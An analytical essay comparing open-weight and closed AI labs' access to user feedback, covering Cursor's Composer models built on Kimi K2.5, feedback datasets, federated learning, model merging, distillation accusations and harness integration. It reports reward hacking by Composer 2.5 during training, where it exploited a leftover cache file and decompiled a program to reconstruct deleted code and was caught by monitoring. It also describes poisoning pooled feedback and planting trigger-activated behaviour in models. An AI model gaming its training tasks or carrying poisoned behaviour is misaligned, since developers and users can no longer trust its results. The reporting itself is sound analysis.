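Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion weights. It had also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that Kimi scored highest of the three on knowledge of software libraries. DeepSeek was better at tracking a file through many edits, but Kimi was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

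Cursor then continued pretraining the model on a large dataset of mostly code, before training it with reinforcement learning on simulated Cursor sessions. The report attributes Composer 2's gains to these two stages and does not mention training on live users' reactions.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
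| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Each model's developer reported the scores in brackets. The others come from Cursor's harness, except Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which Cursor took from a public leaderboard.

On CursorBench, Cursor's private test, Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi, placing it between two leading closed models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, it scored only 0.7 points above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi. The improvement was greatest on CursorBench, which uses the same harness as the training. Cursor wanted this, since Composer only has to work inside Cursor, but it makes the CursorBench result a poor measure of general ability.

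Some of the 25 points may still have come indirectly from users. Cursor chose training tasks to match what developers most often ask for, and a company can learn a good deal from such requests even if it never scores users' reactions. In the podcast, Cassano also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Cursor's position gave it unusual access to code for pretraining.

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. For this version, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to write it again so that the program's tests pass. Cursor could produce such tasks without waiting for a user to need the feature.

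Cursor also found a way to make feedback more precise. A single score at the end of a long session gives little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong. When Composer tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor went back to that step and inserted a hint listing the available tools. The hint raised the probability that the model would choose a valid tool. Cursor then trained the model to match those probabilities at that step without the hint. This is a form of distillation in which the model with the hint teaches the model without it.

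Simulation also produced reward hacking. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the form of a function that Cursor had deleted. In another, it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct missing code. Cursor discovered both with monitoring software, since there was no user to object.

The resulting model, Composer 2.5, scored 63 in Cursor on a combined coding test by Artificial Analysis, close to the 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and the 65 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts the average cost per task at $0.44 for Composer's fast mode and $4.14 for Opus at its highest setting.

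### What Moonshot got back

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Within hours, a developer intercepted the editor's traffic and found a model name that began "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said about a quarter of the computation used to train the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

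Moonshot's licence requires little of such companies. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it added a paragraph to the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text. The addition, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on screen. The rule also covers products built on modified versions of the model, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences.

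Kimi K2.5 also came with a modified MIT licence that allowed commercial use. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the licence's attribution requirement at launch. Moonshot did not complain, and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It also said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks. That partnership may have had its own terms.

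At most, the K2 clause requires a product to display a name on the screen. It does not entitle Moonshot to the improved weights, a record of how people used them or a share of the revenue.

Cursor kept the improved weights and offered Composer 2.5 only through its own product. But it published its training method and some of the low-level code that speeds up training, which Moonshot or any other developer could learn from. Rush also thanked the Kimi K2.5 team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Neither Cursor's posts about Composer nor Moonshot's reply, as VentureBeat describes it, mentions any user feedback going to Moonshot.

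This changes the third premise of the argument from users, that open-weight use scatters the feedback. Composer's users produced a lot of feedback, and it went to a single company that knew how to train on it. But Moonshot lost as much as it would have if the feedback had been scattered across a thousand hosts.

### From an open base to Grok

Cassano said Cursor started from an open model to get something useful to customers quickly, and hoped to replace it with its own base model. According to the announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm, were already training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much computation. In June 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model had 1.5 trillion weights and its training used more than 100,000 chips. He described it as a general model, not just one for programming, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹*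 (2026).

In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). Every Cursor plan included it from the first day (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). When SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two could now build together. By November, the model menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but no longer Composer (Cursor, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*). Customers can still choose some open-weight models, and the terminal version now supports several (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

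It is unclear whether reactions from Cursor's users now help train Grok. In the Composer 2.5 announcement, Cursor said the new model would benefit from the two companies' "combined data" but did not say whether that included users' reactions. If it did, Moonshot's open weights helped build a product whose feedback now goes to one of Moonshot's competitors.

### Whether live feedback favours closed labs

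Composer partly supports Lambert's claim, in Interconnects AI, that learning from people's work with agents is the "first clear technical area" in which closed labs can dominate. Cursor trained a commercial agent on users' live reactions, which it could do because it owned the product, and measured an improvement. But the known gain is small. Most of the documented progress from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 came from pretraining and simulated tasks, which an open-weight developer can also use. Cursor was also not a frontier lab at the time, and it got close to the frontier in its own field by starting from open weights.

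Lambert says only that closed labs are "potentially" training on such feedback directly. Cursor's results can't show how much Anthropic or OpenAI have trained on it, or what they would gain from it with more users and stronger models.

Real-time RL does not require closed weights. Moonshot could serve a version of Kimi in its own app, train it on users' reactions and publish the weights every few months. Users elsewhere would get the improvements late. Competitors could also build on the published weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and benefit from what Moonshot had learned from its customers. A closed lab can keep such improvements for its own product.

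## Whether scattered feedback can be pooled or replaced

Suppose an insurance company runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers. A claims handler asks for a summary of a policy, and the model leaves out the clause that excludes flood damage. She adds the clause and moves on. Moonshot could use her correction, since people at other firms also need summaries that keep the exclusions. But the correction can get lost at several points before it reaches Moonshot's next round of training.

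### Where a correction gets lost

If the handler corrects the summary in a word processor, the insurer may never record the correction, because its server holds only the request and the faulty answer. To keep the correction, the insurer would need software that links it to the answer, as Cursor's editor does for code.

If the insurer keeps a record, it will probably include the customer's name, address and claim. A program can remove such details, but it will miss some. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes running such a program on every chat that volunteers donate, yet still warns against assuming that a shared text is fully anonymous. An insurer has more to lose than a volunteer, so its lawyers may refuse to share anything.

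The insurer also has little reason to share. Suppose checking and approving a batch of corrections costs it $1,000, and the improved model then saves each of 500 firms, including the insurer, $50. The corrections are worth $25,000 to the firms together but only $50 to the insurer, and some of the other firms are its competitors.

Another problem is that many firms run a compressed or fine-tuned copy of a model, so the missing clause may be a result of the compression or fine-tuning. Even if the fault is in the original model, Moonshot may already be training a later version that no longer makes the mistake.

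Finally, someone at Moonshot has to receive the correction, judge whether it is right and add it to the training data. The insurer may have bought its system from an installer and have no contact with Moonshot.

A closed lab would lose some of the same feedback. It can't see edits made in another company's word processor, and it can't train on the insurer's data if their contract forbids it. Open models are therefore probably at a greater disadvantage in consumer apps and coding tools than in confidential work inside companies.

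### Public collections of conversations

Since 2023, researchers and volunteers have built public collections of conversations for developers to train on. Volunteers wrote both the questions and the assistant's answers in OpenAssistant, one of the first, so it contains no reactions to a real model. ShareGPT, a browser extension, gathered more than 400,000 ChatGPT conversations. Its makers published 90,000 of them before the service closed.

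Larger collections came from offering people free access to models in return for their data. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes how LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a website where people could talk to one model or compare two. The site gathered a million conversations between 210,000 people and 25 models from April to August 2023. WildChat gave people free use of OpenAI's GPT models if they agreed to share their chats.

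ShareLM combines several of these collections and adds chats that people donate through a browser extension. The extension keeps each chat on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can rate or delete it first. By August 2024 ShareLM had over 2.3 million conversations, but the extension still had few users. Its makers cite *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Don-Yehiya and 19 others, to argue that better collection tools should be a high priority.

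Chats can contain feedback even when nobody asks for a rating. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found explicit feedback in up to 30% of the conversations they checked by hand. They then used a program to extract hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations.

The newest collections cover coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) presents almost 18,000 sessions from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and agreed to publish the logs, which include the agent's commands and edits as well as the conversation. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions, about 35 times as many, because it uses logs from agents that run on GitHub's own platform, so no developer had to install anything. Nearly all of its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot agent.

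The difference in size supports the ShareLM paper's suggestion that whoever serves a model is better placed to collect conversations than individual users are. For open-weight models, this means the hosts. A host such as Fireworks could offer customers a discount for sharing their records, but it would still need their consent and a developer willing to use the data.

### What a model can learn from pooled chats

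The best evidence that pooled chats are useful to an open-weight model comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method needs no ratings. It takes a conversation up to the user's request (x), the answer (y) and the user's next message (o). The model first assigns a probability to each token of the answer from the request alone, and then does so again with the next message in view. The training signal for token *i* is

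Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ].

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the model gave the word "water" a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.06 after seeing the complaint, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely after such a request. The word "YES" is just as likely after the complaint as before, so training hardly changes its probability.

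The researchers applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, improved on all five test scores, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. The tests covered following instructions, creative writing, general knowledge, and hard problems in mathematics and code. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on one test of following instructions but lost 1.2 points on the hard problems. Scores for two versions of Olmo 3 changed by less than two points on every test.

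These gains came from reactions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so feedback on one model can help another, and a correction to a modified copy of Kimi might still be useful to Moonshot. But correctly adjusting for the change of model would require the probabilities that the GPT models assigned to their own words, so Kleine Buening and colleagues had to use an approximation, which they acknowledge introduces some bias.

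The result may not carry over to a frontier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, and larger models can fix more of their mistakes without help. Liu and colleagues also found that chat feedback didn't help on harder questions. Pooled chats seem to raise a small model's scores by a few points, but nobody has shown how they affect a large model.

### Unrepresentative and poisoned feedback

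One objection to open pooling is that contributors differ from the people who will use the model. Some people who come for the free access run the same prompt thousands of times. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered repeated queries out of 1,016,665 English conversations from the expanded WildChat and kept 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the same collection's daily traffic. It excluded 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks or unusually heavy users, which removed 677,000 conversations.

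The coding collections are skewed in other ways. *SWE-chat*'s contributors are early adopters, and *AgentLogs* points out that their sessions appear only if they save the work to the project, which favours sessions that went well. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) filtered an earlier version of *SWE-chat* and found that 31 of every 100 randomly drawn sessions would come from one project, Entire's own logging tool.

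Researchers can correct some of this. That study took sessions from each project in turn, up to four per project, so its 100 sessions covered 41 projects. But each filter makes the collection smaller. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) needed tasks it could rerun from the start, and at least three from each developer, which left 206 of 8,866 sessions, from 13 people. Reweighting also can't add people who were never in the collection, such as the insurer's claims handler.

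The other objection is that someone could deliberately contribute false feedback. A million honest reactions make it hard to change how a model handles common requests, but only twenty of them may concern a particular rare request. An attacker who adds a hundred false reactions to that request controls most of what the model learns about it, yet enlarges the pool by only 0.01%. Testing may not reveal the change. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites research in which researchers planted behaviour that appeared only after a certain trigger, and the behaviour survived several kinds of later training.

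An open pool can reduce the risk of false feedback by limiting how much any contributor adds, requiring an identity, and holding back new data until someone has trained a trial model on it and compared the results. Outsiders can also inspect an open pool, whereas only the lab can inspect a private one. Closed labs face the same risk, since anyone can open an account and press the thumbs-down button. Anthropic has counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that people used to copy its model, and such accounts could also send it false feedback.

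Still, a closed lab knows more about its accounts, including payments, login patterns and all other account activity, and it can keep its filters secret. An open pool that required the same information would lose the contributors who care about privacy. It may therefore be best for several known hosts to run a pool together, with public rules but restricted access.

### Sending updates instead of conversations

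*Federated learning* leaves the data where they are and moves the training. A coordinator sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains it for a while on its own records and sends back only the change in the weights. The coordinator then averages the changes:

new weights = old weights + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from participant *k*, nₖ is the number of examples that participant used, and n is the total number of examples. Every participant receives the new weights, and the next round begins. Google has used the method to improve next-word suggestions in its phone keyboard without uploading what people type.

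This would remove much of the insurer's difficulty with confidentiality. Because an update can still reveal something about the records behind it, participants can mask their updates so that the coordinator can read only the sum. But then the coordinator can't check each update separately, which makes a poisoned one harder to find.

The main obstacle is that Kimi K3, unlike a keyboard model, is too large to fit on a phone. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, discuss how hard K3 will be to fine-tune. Brand says that just loading the weights takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Training needs even more memory, so few users could take part.

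Participants could train LoRA adapters instead, which contain less than 1% as many numbers as the full model. They would still have to load the full model, and the adapters are harder to average. An adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, so averaging each matrix separately doesn't give the average effect. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one firm's adapter is 1 × 3 and another's is 3 × 1. Each has an effect of 3, but averaging the factors separately gives 2 × 2, or 4. The coordinator can avoid this error by averaging the products, but this makes the adapter larger.

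Even then, somebody has to record the corrections, reward the participants and keep them all on the same version. Federated learning is therefore more practical for a group of hospitals or banks that already work together than for thousands of unrelated users. A host that runs many customers' adapters on its own servers could also pool their feedback, if the customers agreed.

### Merging tuned models

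Merging asks less of the participants. Each firm tunes its own copy when it likes and publishes the result, and anyone can combine the copies later. The simplest method takes the original weights θ₀, finds how each tuned version θₖ differs from them, and adds the differences together:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ Σₖ (θₖ − θ₀)

The number λ controls the strength of the changes. If one firm has tuned its copy for contracts and another for spreadsheets, the merged model may be good at both. But if one firm's training raised a weight by 0.3 and the other's lowered it by 0.3, the changes cancel out and both skills may suffer. The copies must also share a base, so differences from Kimi K2.5 can't simply be added to a new base with different weights.

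Merged models have always made up a small share of downloads, and that share has fallen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. Among the most popular models, which the paper examines in detail, merged models accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025. Merging may be more common among less popular models, but a successful way of pooling improvements would probably have produced some popular models.

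In February 2026 Lambert named the ability to "merge, rotate, and share expert models" as one innovation that could let open models win. The others he had in mind were on the scale of a hundredfold cut in training costs. He considers such a breakthrough possible but says predicting it is closer to science fiction than science.

### What comes back from derivative models

The download study gives some reasons to doubt that users' lessons reach the original developers through the many variants on Hugging Face. If they did, formal pooling would matter less.

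Much of the work on derivatives is repackaging. Three groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of recent downloads, mainly for versions of other people's models that take less memory or run in a particular program. Repackaging makes the models available to many more people, but Alibaba learns nothing from a compressed copy of Qwen, and it doesn't receive the reactions of people who run that copy on their own laptops.

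A fine-tuned model can contain new lessons, and if its maker publishes the weights, Alibaba can download and test them. It can also subtract its original model's weights to see every change. But the changes are billions of numbers that don't explain what users disliked. The training data would be more useful, but developers publish it less often than they used to. Models with available training data received 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

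Longpre and colleagues can choose to count a derivative model's downloads toward the developer of its base model. But their data only record downloads from Hugging Face, so they can't show what that developer learns as a result.

Alibaba's record suggests that the feedback a developer gets from derivatives of its models is too little to determine which open-weight lab leads. The share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures that Sequoia Capital quotes. Yet in July 2026, Lambert and Brand placed Moonshot and Z.ai at the open frontier and Alibaba just behind them. This is weak evidence, because Alibaba may have put more effort into its small models, which Lambert thinks are excellent.

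Open-weight developers do benefit from research that others do on their models. Lambert says that much language-model research now uses small Qwen models, so Alibaba can read many experiments on its own models. He also thinks Chinese labs build on one another's published ideas more deliberately than American labs do. This research helps developers improve their methods, but they won't learn from it what individual users needed, such as the flood clause a claims handler was looking for.

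### The open labs' own users

An open-weight developer can also learn from its own subscribers. Brand bought Moonshot's largest coding plan, at $200 a month, about a day after Kimi K3 came out. Programmers who use such plans all day give the model's developer the kind of feedback that Cursor trained on.

The number of users Moonshot can serve depends on how many chips it can spare for them. After K3's release, people online reported constant errors because demand exceeded capacity. Brand also sees an advantage in having fewer users, since labs without ChatGPT's billion users can use more of their computing power for training. An open-weight lab that wants more feedback would have to shift some of that computing power to serving users.

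It is unclear whether these labs already train on their customers' reactions. In July, DeepSeek was updating a preview model daily, and the model visibly improved at generating graphics. Brand took this as a sign of a fast feedback system and compared it with Cursor's. Lambert guessed that DeepSeek was just releasing successive versions from the end of a reinforcement learning run. Both explanations fit what users saw, so the daily updates are poor evidence that an open-weight lab has copied Cursor's method.

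### Simulated tasks and simulated users

Much of post-training doesn't need users, because a program can check the result, but good tasks are scarce. Lambert says that frontier work on training data now consists largely of making problems that are hard for current models and can't be passed by cheating. When he and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, the labs seemed to buy surprisingly little data from outside, though Brand doubts that the labs told them everything. By July, the two were hearing of new Chinese companies that sold data and training tasks.

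A checking program can't detect whether a summary has left out something a claims handler needs. To judge that, developers can try to simulate the user. Most have told an assistant model to play the part, with instructions to be brief and make occasional typing errors. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trained models on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user wanted, and the models learned to write the user's messages from these summaries.

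Such a model can talk to an assistant millions of times, so it can produce a lot of feedback from a limited amount of real data. But it was trained on data from people who used a free chatbot, so it will imitate their reactions and has no data on what annoys an insurer.

Using an AI model as the judge raises a similar problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. They had a model choose between a small model's successful repair and its failed one. The judge chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could repair the original error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it needed a user's hint to do so. So an AI judge is less reliable on the mistakes for which a developer most needs user feedback, although 72% is still well above chance.

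### Distillation from closed models

Distillation can replace some of the feedback that open-weight labs lack. If Anthropic has learned from its users that summaries should keep the exclusions, a developer that trains on Claude's summaries benefits too. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. The advisory puts the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", as Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* reports. All six publish open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, lists the main charges:

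| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025, used the output of millions of requests to Claude and GPT to build Kimi |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extracted written reasoning and reinforcement learning data, and tried to manipulate Claude Code |
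| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies say the companies used fraudulent accounts and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. They call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. They add that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way.

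The American labs had made similar accusations before. In February, Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is an average of about 670 per account.

China rejected the charges the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had taken a different position in private talks in July, according to a US official in a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The official said they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against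 theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which leave little doubt that distillation is common in China. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation is also common outside China, and it is not in itself illegal.

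### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, so the technical arguments are a better guide.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it did. He believes Chinese labs trick Claude and GPT into revealing their step-by-step reasoning and use it as worked examples early in post-training. A few years ago, such examples could have brought a model close to the frontier. Now the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts.

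Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful, because a lab can have the strongest closed model grade each attempt. Lambert replies that this would be too slow and "insanely expensive". A large final training run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts, according to his memory of a post from the American developer Thinking Machines. At ten cents each, 30 million grades would cost $3 million, which a large lab could afford. At a dollar each, they would cost $30 million. Hiding the requests might be harder than paying for them, since 30 million is nearly twice the number Anthropic counted from all the Chinese labs together.

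Lambert also says that researchers have repeatedly failed to get better worked examples from stronger teachers than from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Qwen model. Nobody knows why. He and Brand add that if distillation were enough, anybody could catch up with Kimi by training on its output. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to start post-training its own model, Inkling, whose scores Lambert describes as decent but below the frontier.

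These are good arguments against the agencies' word "core", but they don't show that distillation is unimportant. Lambert himself thinks it can gain a lab a few months in a particular field, and the best open-weight models trail by only about two to ten months. That gain is small relative to everything a model can do, but it could be a large part of the remaining gap. Sequoia Capital similarly holds that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and the frontier.

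Closed labs may also find it easier to protect what they learn from now on. When a model's whole value was in its answers, a rival could train on them. With coding agents, Lambert argued in Interconnects, more of the value lies in the training tasks and their prompts, which are much easier to hide. A customer who watches Claude repair a program doesn't see the thousands of broken programs, tests and scoring rules that Anthropic may have used to teach the skill. If users' complaints helped Anthropic decide which programs to include, that knowledge stays hidden too. Rivals may still obtain some of this. The agencies accuse MiniMax of extracting reinforcement learning data, and rivals can buy similar tasks from the companies that make them.

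Access to closed models could also become harder. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, doubts that abilities gained by distillation will last as the labs get better at detecting it. Brand expects closed labs to keep more of their strongest models from the public, which would leave rivals with older ones to copy.

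Moonshot and its rivals run their own reinforcement learning as well as distilling American models, and a model can learn from a test or a user's complaint whether or not a stronger model exists. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a lab that only distilled, since it would always have to wait for a better model to copy.

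## What is gained by joining model, tools and product

An open-weight lab could find a substitute for all the feedback it lacks and still offer less than a closed lab. A Claude subscriber gets a model, web search, a place to run code and an app that connects them, while someone who downloads Kimi gets only the model's weights. The fifth premise of the argument from users is partly about this difference.

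*Integration* means that one company designs several parts of a product to work together. It is easy to confuse with *scale*, which is how much a company has of something, such as chips or customers, and with *distribution*, which is how its product reaches users. A cloud company that rents out servers for a thousand unrelated models has scale but has integrated none of them. Cursor was small compared with the frontier labs, but it integrated its editor with a model it had built on open weights. An assistant that comes with an office suite has good distribution, even if the suite's maker bought the model from another company.

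### Weights, tools and harness

In Interconnects, Lambert describes an AI system as a mix of weights, tools and a harness. The tools are what the model acts through, such as web search or an isolated computer for running code. The harness joins the tools to the model and to what the user sees. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness more exactly, as three procedures that run in a loop:

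- *C* builds the context, the text that the model gets to read: cₜ = C(sₜ)
- the model π replies with an action: aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)
- *U* carries out the action, records the result oₜ and updates the state: (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)
- *T* decides whether to stop or go round again

The state sₜ contains the files, the history of the work and the remaining budget. Suppose an agent is repairing a login page. *C* selects the instructions, tool descriptions and relevant history. The model replies with a command to run the tests, *U* runs them and adds the output to the history, and *T* checks whether the work is finished. Only the second line uses the model's weights, and the rest is ordinary software that anyone can write.

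### What one owner can adjust together

Lambert argues that a closed lab can design everything from the chips to the user interface as one system, whereas an open-weight model has to work on every host's servers and with many different tools. A lab that knows which chips will run its model can choose a model size that fits their memory. It can also train the model with the tools that customers will use.

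File editing is a simple example. UncoverAlpha, an investor newsletter, quotes Cursor's engineers as saying that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add. Anthropic's models learn to name a piece of text and its replacement. An outside harness has to support both formats, or make some models use one they have practised less. Such training can tie a model to one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 percentage points when they moved to another.

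The harness also affects the cost of running the model. Claude Code begins every request with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Flash took 104 steps on Liu and Han's hard tasks, so it received about 1.7 million tokens of this text per task. A server can store its work on text it has already processed, and hosts charge less when that work is reused. DeepSeek charges 3.3% of the full price, so the 1.7 million tokens cost about as much as 57,000 new ones. At Z.ai's 28.7% rate for GLM-5.3-Flash, they would cost about as much as 495,000. A company that owns both the harness and the servers can plan for this reuse, although Tunguz (2026) thinks an outside harness can reuse stored text just as well.

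Separate suppliers have to rely on standards, which leave gaps. For example, many hosts limit the length of a single response. When Qwen3.8-27B hit the limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. The open-source harness OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts at 445 repair tasks ended in a cut-off response, of which 33 failed. These cut-offs probably explain most of the 8 to 9 points by which OpenCode trailed the other harnesses with that model.

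### When theory expects integration to win

In the 1960s IBM built its System/360 computers from modules, such as processors and disk drives, with fixed rules for connecting them. Other companies could then make drives for IBM's machines without IBM's permission. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and four in five of them made modules instead of whole computers. The business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark used this history to explain the value of modular design, which lets people try several versions of each part and keep the best one without redesigning the rest.

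Suppose four companies each make a model, a set of tools and a harness. The quality of each part varies independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A buyer who has to take all three parts from one company can expect the best package to be 1.8 points above average. A buyer who can combine the best model, tools and harness can expect 3.1 points. An integrated product therefore has to gain at least 1.3 points from the fit between its parts to compete. The advantage of mixing grows with the number of suppliers and with how much the quality of their work varies, though that variation is hard to measure in practice.

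Clayton Christensen, the business professor known for the idea of disruptive innovation, argued in a 2004 talk to open-source businesses that fixed standards limit what engineers can do. He said that while a product isn't good enough, customers pay for performance, so the company that designs all the interdependent parts together wins (the talk is reproduced in Asymco's *Ten years ago*, 2014). The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* calls two parts interdependent if people can't design one without knowing how the other will turn out. Once a product does more than most customers need, they care more about price, speed and getting exactly what they want, and modular products win. Early Macs crashed less than IBM's personal computers, whose open design Christensen called "prematurely modular", but when IBM-style computers became good enough, Apple was left with a niche.

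Profits can also shift to a company's suppliers. IBM once had 70% of the mainframe market and 95% of its profits, but it bought the processor and operating system for its personal computer from outside. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, describe how Intel and Microsoft then captured most of the industry's profits.

The rule is hard to use for forecasting, because nobody knows in advance when a product will be good enough for its customers. In the same talk, Christensen expected mobile phones to become modular and their makers to lose their profits. Most phones did become modular, running Google's Android on hardware from many makers. Yet Apple, which designs its hardware and software together, takes nearly all the profit from smartphones, according to Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026).

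In that article, Ben Thompson argues that profits go to the integrated parts of an industry rather than the interchangeable ones. He adds that an agent needs close integration between model and harness, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which build both, could be much more profitable than seemed likely in late 2025. One piece of evidence is that Microsoft, which had wanted its products to work with any model, tied its Copilot Cowork agent to Anthropic's technology.

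Christensen's rule implies that closed labs have the advantage on agent tasks where even the best systems often fail, while open-weight models have it on tasks where several systems are good enough. Baldwin and Clark's theory suggests that open-weight models also have the advantage wherever people can swap a model or harness without losing much.

### One model in several harnesses

If the fit between model and harness matters a great deal, a model should do best in its maker's own harness, especially on hard tasks. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open harness whose only tool is a command line. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried ten models in seven harnesses on tasks closer to office work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of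 agent research, compares entries on a public leaderboard. Tunguz reports tests by the security company Endor Labs.

| Model and test | Maker's own harness | Other harnesses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard code repairs | Claude Code: 36, 37 and 36 solved | OpenCode: 38; mini-SWE-agent: 37 | Liu and Han |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same repairs | DeepSeek's harness: 21 solved | 19 to 23 solved | Liu and Han |
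| GPT-5.6 Sol, 274 office-type tasks | Codex: 69.8 points | 66.5 to 73.1 points | Yao and colleagues |
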